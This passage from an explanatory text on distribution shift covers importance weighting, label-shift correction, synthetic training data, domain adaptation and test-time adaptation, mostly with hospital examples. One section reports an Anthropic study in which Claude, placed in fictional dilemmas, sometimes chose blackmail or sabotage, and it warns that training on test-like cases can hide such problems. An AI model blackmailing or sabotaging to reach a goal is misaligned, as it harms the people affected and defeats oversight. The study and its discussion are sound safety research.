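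Adding labelled target examples to the training data requires the fewest assumptions, because they reflect every difference from the source, including any change in how the disease is defined. It is hard to predict how many a team will need. Adding a single slide helped in Camelyon17, while adding about 1,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures made almost no difference.

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured the effect of adding target images a few at a time. Their network outlines the fetal head in an ultrasound image and calculates its circumference. They trained it on about 800 images from hospital machines in the Netherlands, and its average error on such images was 2.3 mm. On images from a $1,350 handheld probe at an American clinic, its measurements differed from the hospital's same-day record by an average of 16.1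 mm.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 2 to 27 handheld images, continuing its training from the existing parameters. They tested each version on a patient they had left out. Fine-tuning on two images made the network significantly worse. From four images upwards, the error fell by 0.75 mm each time the number of images doubled. The best result, with 16 images, was only 1.4 mm better than the unmodified network, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.5 mm worse to 3.3 mm better. With only 18 test patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

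Two simpler changes achieved more than fine-tuning. The network takes images that are wider than they are tall, but the probe produces tall ones. Squeezing them into the wider shape gave an average error of 49.5 mm, which fell to 16.1 mm when the researchers preserved the proportions and cropped each image around the head. For ten patients, they could compare the network's measurement with the sonographer's on the same image. The network's measurement was lower every time, by 8.1 mm on average, and correcting it by a single constant reduced the average disagreement to 3.5 mm. This correction did not bring the network's measurements closer to the hospital record, so part of the 16.1 mm is probably disagreement between two scans rather than network error.

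Pretraining can reduce the number of labels a team needs. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a foundation model on 512 labelled head scans worked about as well as using a full training set at least 16 times as large. But that comparison was within one data set, so it doesn't show how many labels a new hospital would need.

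### When to keep the source data

A team with some target examples can train on source and target data together or fine-tune on the target data alone. Joint training suits data in which the same input has the same label in both sets, such as cat pictures from the web and from users. It does not suit house prices in Detroit and New York, because identical houses have different prices in the two cities.

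Suppose a house of a certain size sells for $200,000 in Detroit and $900,000 in New York. A model whose only input is size, trained with squared error on equal numbers of houses from each city, will predict the average, $550,000. With ten Detroit houses for every New York one, it will predict about $264,000. Adding more Detroit data makes the New York predictions worse, and a larger network wouldn't help, because the input doesn't indicate the city. Adding the city as an input would help, though Ng rarely sees teams do this. The same problem arises when two hospitals define sepsis differently.

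Even consistent source data can dominate training if there is much more of it. For 5,000 user pictures and 200,000 web pictures, Ng suggests minimising

total loss = Σ_user L + β · Σ_web L

With β = 1/40, the two sources have equal influence, and the team can choose β by trying several values on the development set. Ng presents this as a compromise for teams that can't train a large enough network for long enough to do well on both sources.

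Fine-tuning on the target alone can also make the network lose abilities it had before, because the loss no longer includes source examples and so doesn't penalise new mistakes on them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the error at a new hospital from 20% to 12% but raises it at the old one from 8% to 14%. If three quarters of the patients attend the old hospital, overall error rises from 11% to 13.5%. A team that will still serve the old hospital should test the new version there too, or keep some of that hospital's data in the training data.

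### Retraining only the last layer

A typical image network converts a picture into perhaps 2,048 features, and its last layer combines these into a score for each class. With two classes, that layer has about 4,000 parameters, out of some 25 million in the whole network. Retraining only the last layer takes fewer examples and doesn't change the features. The team can also keep a separate last layer for each hospital, so that retraining for one doesn't reduce accuracy at another.

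Retraining the last layer can help only if the features already contain the information needed for the target data. On ObjectNet, a network with a retrained last layer still misclassified half of the photos.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses the method against shortcuts. The paper's premise is that ordinary training teaches a network the real features as well as the shortcut, but the last layer relies too heavily on the shortcut. That layer is therefore retrained on a small balanced set, such as one where a website's logo appears equally often on pictures with and without cats. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-affected group, but the model remains susceptible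 to spurious correlations. A team also has to identify the shortcut before it can build the balanced set.

### How importance weighting works

Importance weighting needs target inputs but no target labels. It assumes covariate shift, so that a model's chance of error on a given input, r(x), is the same in the source and the target. The target error is then

R_target = Σ p_target(x) · r(x) = Σ p_source(x) · [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] · r(x)

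The second expression is an average over the source, with each example multiplied by its importance weight w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x). A team can therefore estimate the target error, or train a model to reduce it, using only source labels.

Estimating the two densities separately is difficult for anything as complex as an image, but a domain classifier gives their ratio directly. If d(x) is its estimated probability that x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

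w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of examples it trained on. Take the hospitals where old patients make up 20% of the source and 70% of the target, and train the classifier on equal numbers from each. For an old patient, d is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78, and the weight is 3.5. For a young one, d is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 0.27, and the weight is 0.375. The probabilities have to be well calibrated. An overconfident classifier that gave old patients 0.9 would assign them a weight of 9.

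Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size measures roughly how many equally weighted examples would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 800 young and 200 old patients, the weights sum to 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 2,562.5. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390. If the model errs on 5% of young and 20% of old patients, the weighted error of 15.5% has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The standard error would be 1.8 points with a random sample of 390 target patients and 1.1 points with 1,000.

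### When the source and target barely overlap

If only 1% of the source patients were old, each old patient would have a weight of 70, and 1,000 patients would give about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. The ten old patients would carry 70% of the total weight, so one unusual case among them could noticeably change the result.

If the source had no old patients, weighting could not add any. Each young patient would have a weight of 0.3, and the model would learn nothing about the old patients who make up the other 70% of the target. The team can detect this from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be 0.3 here. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would hide the problem.

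Poor overlap is likely with image data. The NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays are so easy to tell apart that a domain classifier would give nearly every source image a weight near zero. Most of the differences between the two hospitals' images, such as the metal markers, have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that such irrelevant differences increase the variance even when the weights are exactly right.

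Their method first trains a network to compress each input into a few features that predict the label, then calculates the weights from those features alone. If the features keep everything relevant to the label, the bound on the model's excess error shrinks faster as data are added. For fairly smooth relationships (a smoothness of 2 in their formula), halving the part of the bound that comes from the weights takes about 23 times as much data with five features, but 2⁵² times as much with 100 raw input variables, which is practically impossible. These are upper bounds, so actual performance may be better. On six data sets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

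Compression can also discard relevant information. Patients with the same compressed features may then have a different chance of disease in the source than in the target, even though P(y|x) is the same for the full inputs. In that case, the weights would no longer correct the shift.

### Weighting in large neural networks

When a model is too simple to fit all the training data, the example weights determine which examples it gets wrong. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so there are no mistakes to trade off.

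In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often, as expected. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the share of test pictures they classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights.

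Theory for simpler, linear networks suggests why reweighting can have little effect. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the network's outputs more extreme. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes then dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the position farthest from them. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

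L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton consider L2 regularisation an awkward solution because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting with no obvious connection to the shift. Removing examples of one class did change the networks' predictions. To turn 800 young and 200 old patients into a 30/70 mix, a team could keep all the old patients and 86 of the young ones. That would leave 286 examples, fewer than the effective 390 with weights, but the effect of the new mix would not fade during training.

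Many teams stop training long before the effect of weighting disappears. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, whereas their most heavily weighted versions needed more than 100 to settle. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this early period. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, the weighted and unweighted networks end up the same, so weighting helps only if training stops before that happens.

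Most of this evidence comes from weighting classes rather than kinds of input. Vo (2025) tried weighting kinds of input in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and found no benefit. But all the networks in that test, including one trained without any shift, correctly told animals from vehicles only about 50% of the time. The task should have been easy, so the experiment was probably faulty.

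Weighting may help one group at another's expense. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) compares two groups, one of which has the predicted outcome more often. Across six types of classifier, weighting generally reduced missed cases in the group where the outcome was rarer and increased them in the other. When the outcome was more common in a minority group, the share of that group's cases that were missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. For one decision tree, weighting widened the gap between the two groups from 0.3 to 4.3 points.

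None of this affects the use of weights to estimate error. A finished model's mistakes on the development set are fixed, so weighting them still gives an estimate of its error on the target distribution if the assumptions hold.

### Correcting for a new disease rate

If the shift is pure label shift, the team needs only the model's predictions on target patients. The equation that relates the share of patients flagged to the disease rate can be rearranged:

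π = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the source data and flags 26% of the target patients. The estimated disease rate among them is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%.

With 1,000 target patients, sampling error in the share flagged gives this estimate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the denominator would be only 0.2 and the standard error 7.8 points, so the method works poorly with a weak model. If the team had measured specificity on only 100 healthy patients, uncertainty in that source figure alone would add a standard error of about 3 points.

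The team then adjusts each patient's calibrated score with the odds formula for a changed disease rate. If half the patients in the training data were ill, a score of 60% becomes a risk of 27%. The team could instead retrain the model with class weights, but adjusting the scores is quicker and does not depend on when training stops.

The estimate is wrong if the classes look different in the target data, for example because a scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy. If the true disease rate is still 20% but specificity falls to 70%, the model flags 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of patients, and the formula gives a disease rate of 40%. The adjusted scores will then be too high for everyone, in addition to the false alarms the scanner causes.

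The three mammogram networks that Moffett and colleagues moved from Duke to Emory show how large the error can be. Applying the formula to their published figures gives these estimates for Emory:

| Network | Share of images flagged | Estimated share malignant | True share malignant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAIA-BL | 88% | 113% | 26% |
| ProtoPNet | 61% | 68% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 67% | 78% | 26% |

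An estimate of 113% is impossible, so the team would know that the assumption had failed. The other two are wrong by more than 40 points but look possible. A better check uses all the scores, not just the share flagged. Under label shift, the target scores should be a mixture of the source scores for sick and healthy patients in the estimated proportions. If no mixture fits, the classes must look different in the target than in the source. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption, so labeling a small random sample from the target is still sensible.

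### Making new training examples

A team that knows how the target data differs from its training data can sometimes alter the training data to match. It can blur sharp web pictures to resemble phone pictures, or add recorded road noise to speech from a quiet room. The altered examples keep their original labels, so the team can make as many as it likes without further labeling.

Ng warns that synthesized data can look or sound more varied than they are. If a team has 1,000 hours of speech and one hour of car noise, it has to reuse the noise. Most people wouldn't notice the repetition, but a network can overfit to that hour and then fail on cars that sound different. A thousand hours of noise from only ten cars has a similar weakness. Ng also gives the example of a video game with 20 car designs, where a team could generate 100,000 realistic pictures that show only those 20 designs.

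Problems with synthetic data can be hard to spot. A team with noise recordings from ten cars can mix eight into the training clips and the other two into the development clips. A higher error with the two unfamiliar cars would show that the network had overfitted to the eight. The final test still requires real recordings from the target distribution, because both sets of synthetic clips could sound unlike real ones in the same way. Ng reports that teams have sometimes needed weeks to make synthetic data close enough to the real distribution to have a significant effect.

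### Generated medical images

Image generators can produce new X-rays or retinal photographs, but a generator trained only on source data has no information about the target. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) tested four generators that learned only from the classifier's own training set. Across six data sets, adding the generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and cropping images, produced most of the largest gains. These tests involved no shift between training and test data, so they do not show that the generated images would help at a new hospital.

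Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding generated cases to the training data in *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*. Their model predicts which diabetic patients will develop eye disease needing closer monitoring or treatment within two years, as about 2% do. They trained a generator on images of 72,559 eyes from south-east London and used it to produce extra positive cases. With two generated cases for each real one, AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.845 on other London patients but fell from 0.756 to 0.717 on patients from Birmingham.

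Neither result is conclusive. The London gain had a p-value of 0.044, but the researchers compared four altered training sets with the original, so one result at that level could easily occur by chance. The Birmingham data included fewer than 60 eyes that developed the disease, and the fall was not statistically significant. Birmingham also had many more South Asian patients and fewer Black patients than London, and extra images modelled on London's patients would not correct that difference.

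Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) had better results with chest X-rays in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, using 68,000 X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. They then generated 565,000 X-rays, varying patients' age, sex and ethnicity, and trained classifiers in several ways. All the real training images came from that hospital. The table gives the average AUC over a range of findings.

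| Test data | 66,000 real images | Real and generated images mixed | Generated images first, then real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training on the generated images first and then fine-tuning on the real ones did best on every data set, though it only matched mixing on CheXpert. One likely reason is that real images made up only about a tenth of the mixture, so the generator's errors had a large influence. Fine-tuning on real images may correct some of those errors. The mixed model started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, while the other started from scratch, so the order of training was not the only difference between them.

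A model first trained on the generated images needed fewer than 10,000 real ones to match the model trained on 66,000. But a hospital with 10,000 labelled X-rays couldn't reproduce this alone, because the generator was trained on 68,000 real ones. The hospital would need a generator that someone else had trained on similar images.

General-purpose image generators might be able to supply training data. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from Google's Nano Banana and tested them on real images.

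| Task and test data | AUC, generated images only | AUC, comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 (same number of real images) |
| Pneumonia, RSNA | 0.877 | 0.908 (same number of real images) |
| Kidney stones, CT | 0.711 | 0.749 (same number of real images) |
| Retinal detachment, public data | 0.963 | 0.937 (VisionFM, an eye-image foundation model) |
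| Retinal detachment, private data | 0.663 | 0.628 (VisionFM) |

Real training images did better than generated ones in all three comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the intervals were wide, so the two may not be equally good. Performance also depended heavily on details of the generated images. Before the researchers cropped out digital watermarks and unusually wide framing, the AUC on the Chest X-Ray dataset was only 0.643.

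The drop from 0.963 to 0.663 for retinal detachment may mean that Nano Banana's training data included the public images, a general risk that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. But VisionFM's AUC fell by about as much, so the private data may be harder or have different labels. In several tasks, models trained on generated images also tended to overestimate patients' risk, an error that AUC doesn't measure.

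Other results vary just as much. Suleman and colleagues cite a study in which adding generated lesions raised external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports little or no improvement over conventional augmentation when real data are very scarce. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) found that the gap between training on real and synthetic scans was larger on a collection that the generator had not been trained on. A team at a new hospital faces the same situation, so it should test a generator on real images from that hospital before relying on it.

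### Matching the test instead of the target

A team can also make its training data resemble a particular test so closely that the test stops being informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. The test put Claude, the company's language model, in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmail or sabotage. The researchers wanted Claude to behave well in general, and the dilemmas were only a sample of the situations in which it might behave badly.

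Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. Some showed an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. Others showed it advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, a situation quite different from the test. The researchers measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
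| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test greatly improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, with a small fraction of the data. Using examples unlike the test was not enough, because the quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the replies to follow its guidelines more closely, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

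Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test makes its remaining problems harder to detect. The same can happen in medicine when a team tests a model at one outside hospital, gets a poor result and adds some of that hospital's patients to the training set. A better score on the hospital's other patients shows that the model now works there. The team still needs to test the model at a hospital whose data the team has not used to find out whether it will work at hospitals in general.

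## Domain adaptation and harmonisation: what they fix and what they do not

Importance weighting changes how much each training image counts but not the images themselves, so it fails when two hospitals' images barely overlap. Domain adaptation changes the features a network extracts so that the part that makes the diagnosis can't distinguish between the hospitals. Harmonisation changes the images, or the encoder that turns them into features, for the same purpose. Most of these methods need no target labels, but they rely on assumptions that can't be verified from unlabelled images.

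### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a source-trained model can do on the target. It holds for every model h in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

A labelled development set from the source measures the source error.

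The distance d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between models in this family. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source patients and some fraction of target patients. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½d. If some pair disagrees on 4% of source patients and 30% of target patients, ½d is at least 0.26. Measuring d requires no labels because it compares the models' predictions only with each other.

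The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can reach. If one model gets 2% of source patients and 3% of target patients wrong, λ is at most 5%. Suppose instead that two hospitals see identical patients but define sepsis differently, so that 10% of patients would get different labels. Every model is wrong about each of those patients at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

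To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

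To estimate the distance, a team can train a domain classifier. If it errs on a share e of a balanced mixture, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for a classifier that is never wrong. (Strictly, the classifier must come from a richer family, one that can mark the inputs on which two of the original models disagree.) The full theorem also allows for the error in estimating d from a sample:

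4√[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each set, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility. For a linear classifier, v is the number of features plus one. With 2,048 features, 100,000 images from each hospital and δ = 5%, this term alone is 2.8. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 550 million images from each hospital.

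The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why methods fail than for predicting error. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that the theory does not tightly explain how well ordinarily trained networks perform outside their source domain.

Ben-David and colleagues also considered training with a few labelled target examples by minimising α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α lowers this limit but gives more weight to the small, noisy target sample. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate values of α did better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting all examples equally.

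### Adversarial adaptation

If d is large, one response is to look for features that make it small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, do this with a network in three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The extractor turns some labelled source images and some unlabelled target images into features.
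2. The label predictor predicts the diagnosis for the source images, which gives a label loss.
3. The domain classifier predicts which set each image came from, which gives a domain loss.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each change their parameters to lower their own loss.
5. The extractor changes its parameters to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The extractor thus minimises

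label loss − w × domain loss

where w sets the strength of the adaptation. Ordinary training software can do all this with one extra component between the extractor and the domain classifier, a gradient reversal layer. It passes the features forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. After training, the team discards the domain classifier.

Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem. The labelled source set was two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and the unlabelled target set was the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network separated the source classes but misclassified some target points, while the adversarial network classified every point in both sets correctly. The classes were equally common in both sets, and the rotation was small enough that matching the two sets also matched each crescent to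 its own rotated copy. Adversarial adaptation relies on similar conditions holding in real data.

### Correlation alignment

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replace the domain classifier with a formula. At each step, they calculate the covariance matrix of the features for a batch of source images and for a batch of target images. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With q features, the alignment loss is

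‖C_source − C_target‖² / (4q²)

where the numerator adds up the squared differences between matching entries. Suppose there are two features. In the source, their variances are 4 and 2 and their covariance is 1. In the target, both variances are 2 and the covariance is 0. The squared differences are 4, 0, 1 and 1 (the covariance appears twice in the matrix), so the loss is 6/16, or 0.375.

Training minimises the label loss on the source plus w times the alignment loss. It needs both, because a network that mapped every image to the same point would have an alignment loss of zero but be useless. Sun and Saenko chose w so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

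They tested the method on Office, a benchmark of 31 kinds of object with images from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Average accuracy across the six pairs of source and target rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points when adapting from Amazon to the webcam, but by only 0.3 points from the SLR to the webcam, where it was already 95.4%.

Two sets of features can have equal covariances and still differ. If a new scanner adds the same amount to a feature in every image, the covariance doesn't change, so this loss doesn't measure the shift. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics. The method is simpler to train than the adversarial one, but it also needs labelled source images and unlabelled target images during training. If the hospital later buys another scanner, the team has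 to repeat the adaptation.

### Why aligned features can fail

Alignment makes d smaller, but it can make λ larger, and the team can't measure λ without target labels.

The simplest failure comes from a difference in disease rates. Suppose half the source patients are ill but only 10% of the target patients are, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets. Any classifier that uses those features must then flag the same share of patients in each. If it is perfect on the source, it flags 50%. In the target it also flags 50%, and at most 10% of patients can be correct positives, so at least 40% are false alarms. More generally, when the features match exactly,

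source error + target error ≥ |π_source − π_target|

where π is the disease rate. Better alignment and better source accuracy can't get round this.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a related bound that also covers imperfect alignment. For rates of 50% and 10% and perfect alignment, it implies a combined error of at least about 7%, a much weaker bound than the 40% from counting. They also trained adversarial networks to recognise digits in one collection and tested them on another. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, because the collections contain the ten digits in different proportions. A team with only source labels would not have noticed the decline or known when to stop.

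Alignment can still fail when disease rates are equal. In Zhao and colleagues' simplest example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right about every input, so λ is 0. Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect, but the positives are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Whatever label a classifier gives a value is wrong in exactly one of the two sets, so λ rises to 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong about every target input.

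Shortcuts create a similar problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a geometric example to show that adaptation is impossible without overlap or further assumptions. In a medical version, every source patient with cloudy lungs has the marker "L" on the X-ray and every source patient with clear lungs has "R", while in the target the pairing is reversed. Half the patients in each set have cloudy lungs, so half have each marker. An extractor that keeps only the lungs and one that keeps only the marker both align the two sets perfectly and allow perfect predictions on the source. If cloudy lungs indicate the disease, the lung extractor leads to no errors on the target, while the marker extractor leads to a wrong prediction for every patient. The source labels and target images provide no way to tell which extractor is right.

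*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the combination of invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It proposes weighting the source classes to the target's estimated rates, then matching the features within each class. If 10% of target patients are ill and the source is weighted to match, a perfect classifier on aligned features would flag the correct proportion of the target. But the team must estimate the target's disease rate without labels, and the estimate can be wrong if sick or healthy patients look different in the target than in the source.

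### Training for sites that nobody has seen

Domain generalisation uses several labelled sources and no target data. A team can use the two alignment methods here to make the sources resemble each other, in the hope that data from a new hospital will resemble them too.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training source. Suppose cloudy lungs mean pneumonia in 80% of cases at both hospitals A and B, while a particular marker goes with pneumonia in 90% of cases at A and 60% at B. The best use of the marker differs between the hospitals, so the method penalises relying on it. If the marker had the same link with pneumonia at A and B, the method would not penalise it, even if the link were different at a third hospital absent from the training data.

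Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. In a toy case from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one model is wrong on 30% of examples in every domain. Another makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong on 50% of examples in the rest. Ordinary training on pooled data produces the second model, because its average error is only 25%, while worst-group training produces the first. This protects the groups that the team has identified and labelled, but the model could still do worse at a new hospital than on any of them.

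*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether domain generalisation methods help when they are all compared under the same conditions. Earlier studies had used different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, has seven data sets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing a model, because its users have no target data to tune it on. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled source data matched the best published results. The 2021 version of the paper reports that no algorithm in DomainBed beat ordinary training by more than one point under the same conditions.

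Later tables mostly show similar results. PACS is a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, in which models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for ordinary training, 86.2% for correlation alignment, 84.4% for worst-group training, 83.7% for adversarial training and 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation. These figures come from earlier publications, so they are not new evidence. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) lists 86.7% for ordinary training on PACS. The two papers' figures for ordinary training therefore differ by 1.2 points, which is more than correlation alignment's 0.7-point lead over ordinary training in the first paper.

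A method's large gains and losses on individual data sets can also cancel out in its average. In the 2025 table, ordinary training averages 68.7% over seven data sets and a method called ARM averages 68.1%. But ARM is 5.4 points better than ordinary training on coloured digits and 5.3 points worse on DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in several styles.

The newest large comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks with the same splits and tuning for every method. These are some of the results with several training sources:

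| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That description fits the sentiment task, but the best method removed more than a quarter of the errors on motor faults and gained five points on the kitchen task. It is hard to know which method to pick, since MBCD, the best method on the kitchen task in the table, scored below ordinary training on motor faults. The third column also slightly overstates how well adaptation works, because it takes the highest test score of eight methods. Even that score is far below that of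 a model trained on the target.

*PAPT++* (2026) lists ordinary, adversarial, correlation-aligned and worst-group training within 0.3 points of each other, all with a single source. The last three methods compare sources, so with only one they have almost nothing to work on, and the result is weak evidence either way. Results from Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, are more informative. Correlation alignment and invariant risk minimisation both did worse than ordinary training at the fifth hospital, although the scores varied widely between runs.

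*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooling the sources is suboptimal when the rule that links inputs to labels differs between domains, as it does for house prices in Detroit and New York. It also shows that a model with information about the domain can do better in such cases. When one rule can label all the data, teams should compare specialised methods against well-tuned ordinary training. The same paper cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, an ordinary method with extra tuning, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

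### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to new patients using their unlabelled data. This step doesn't require the original training data, which helps when a hospital can't share its images.

The simplest form of adaptation updates normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The network normally uses means and standard deviations stored during training. Adaptation replaces them with values computed from the current batch of target images.

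Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Half the training patients were sick, so the network stores a mean of 1 and flags everyone above it, including 2% of healthy patients. If a new scanner adds 3 to every value, the network flags practically everyone. If the stored mean is then replaced with the mean of a large target batch where half the patients are sick, the threshold rises to 4 and false alarms return to 2%.

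The repair depends on the mix of patients in the batch:

| Sick patients in the batch | Recalculated mean | Healthy patients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 34% |
| None | 3.0 | 50% |

The update can't distinguish between values lowered by the scanner and values that are lower because the batch has fewer sick patients, so it corrects for both. Feature alignment fails for the same reason when disease rates differ between domains.

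A small batch can have an unrepresentative mix of sick and healthy patients by chance. If half of all patients are sick, about one in seven batches of eight patients contains two sick patients or fewer. With exactly two sick patients, the mean is about 3.5 and the network flags 16% of the healthy patients. A patient's result could therefore depend on who else was in the batch. Averaging over several hundred patients, or blending the new averages with the stored ones, reduces this problem but makes the model slower to adapt. Vision transformers, the design behind most recent pathology encoders, normally use layer normalisation, which treats each image separately and has no batch averages to update.

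Another version changes some of the network's parameters, often only those in its normalisation layers, to make its predictions more confident. It minimises the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log p

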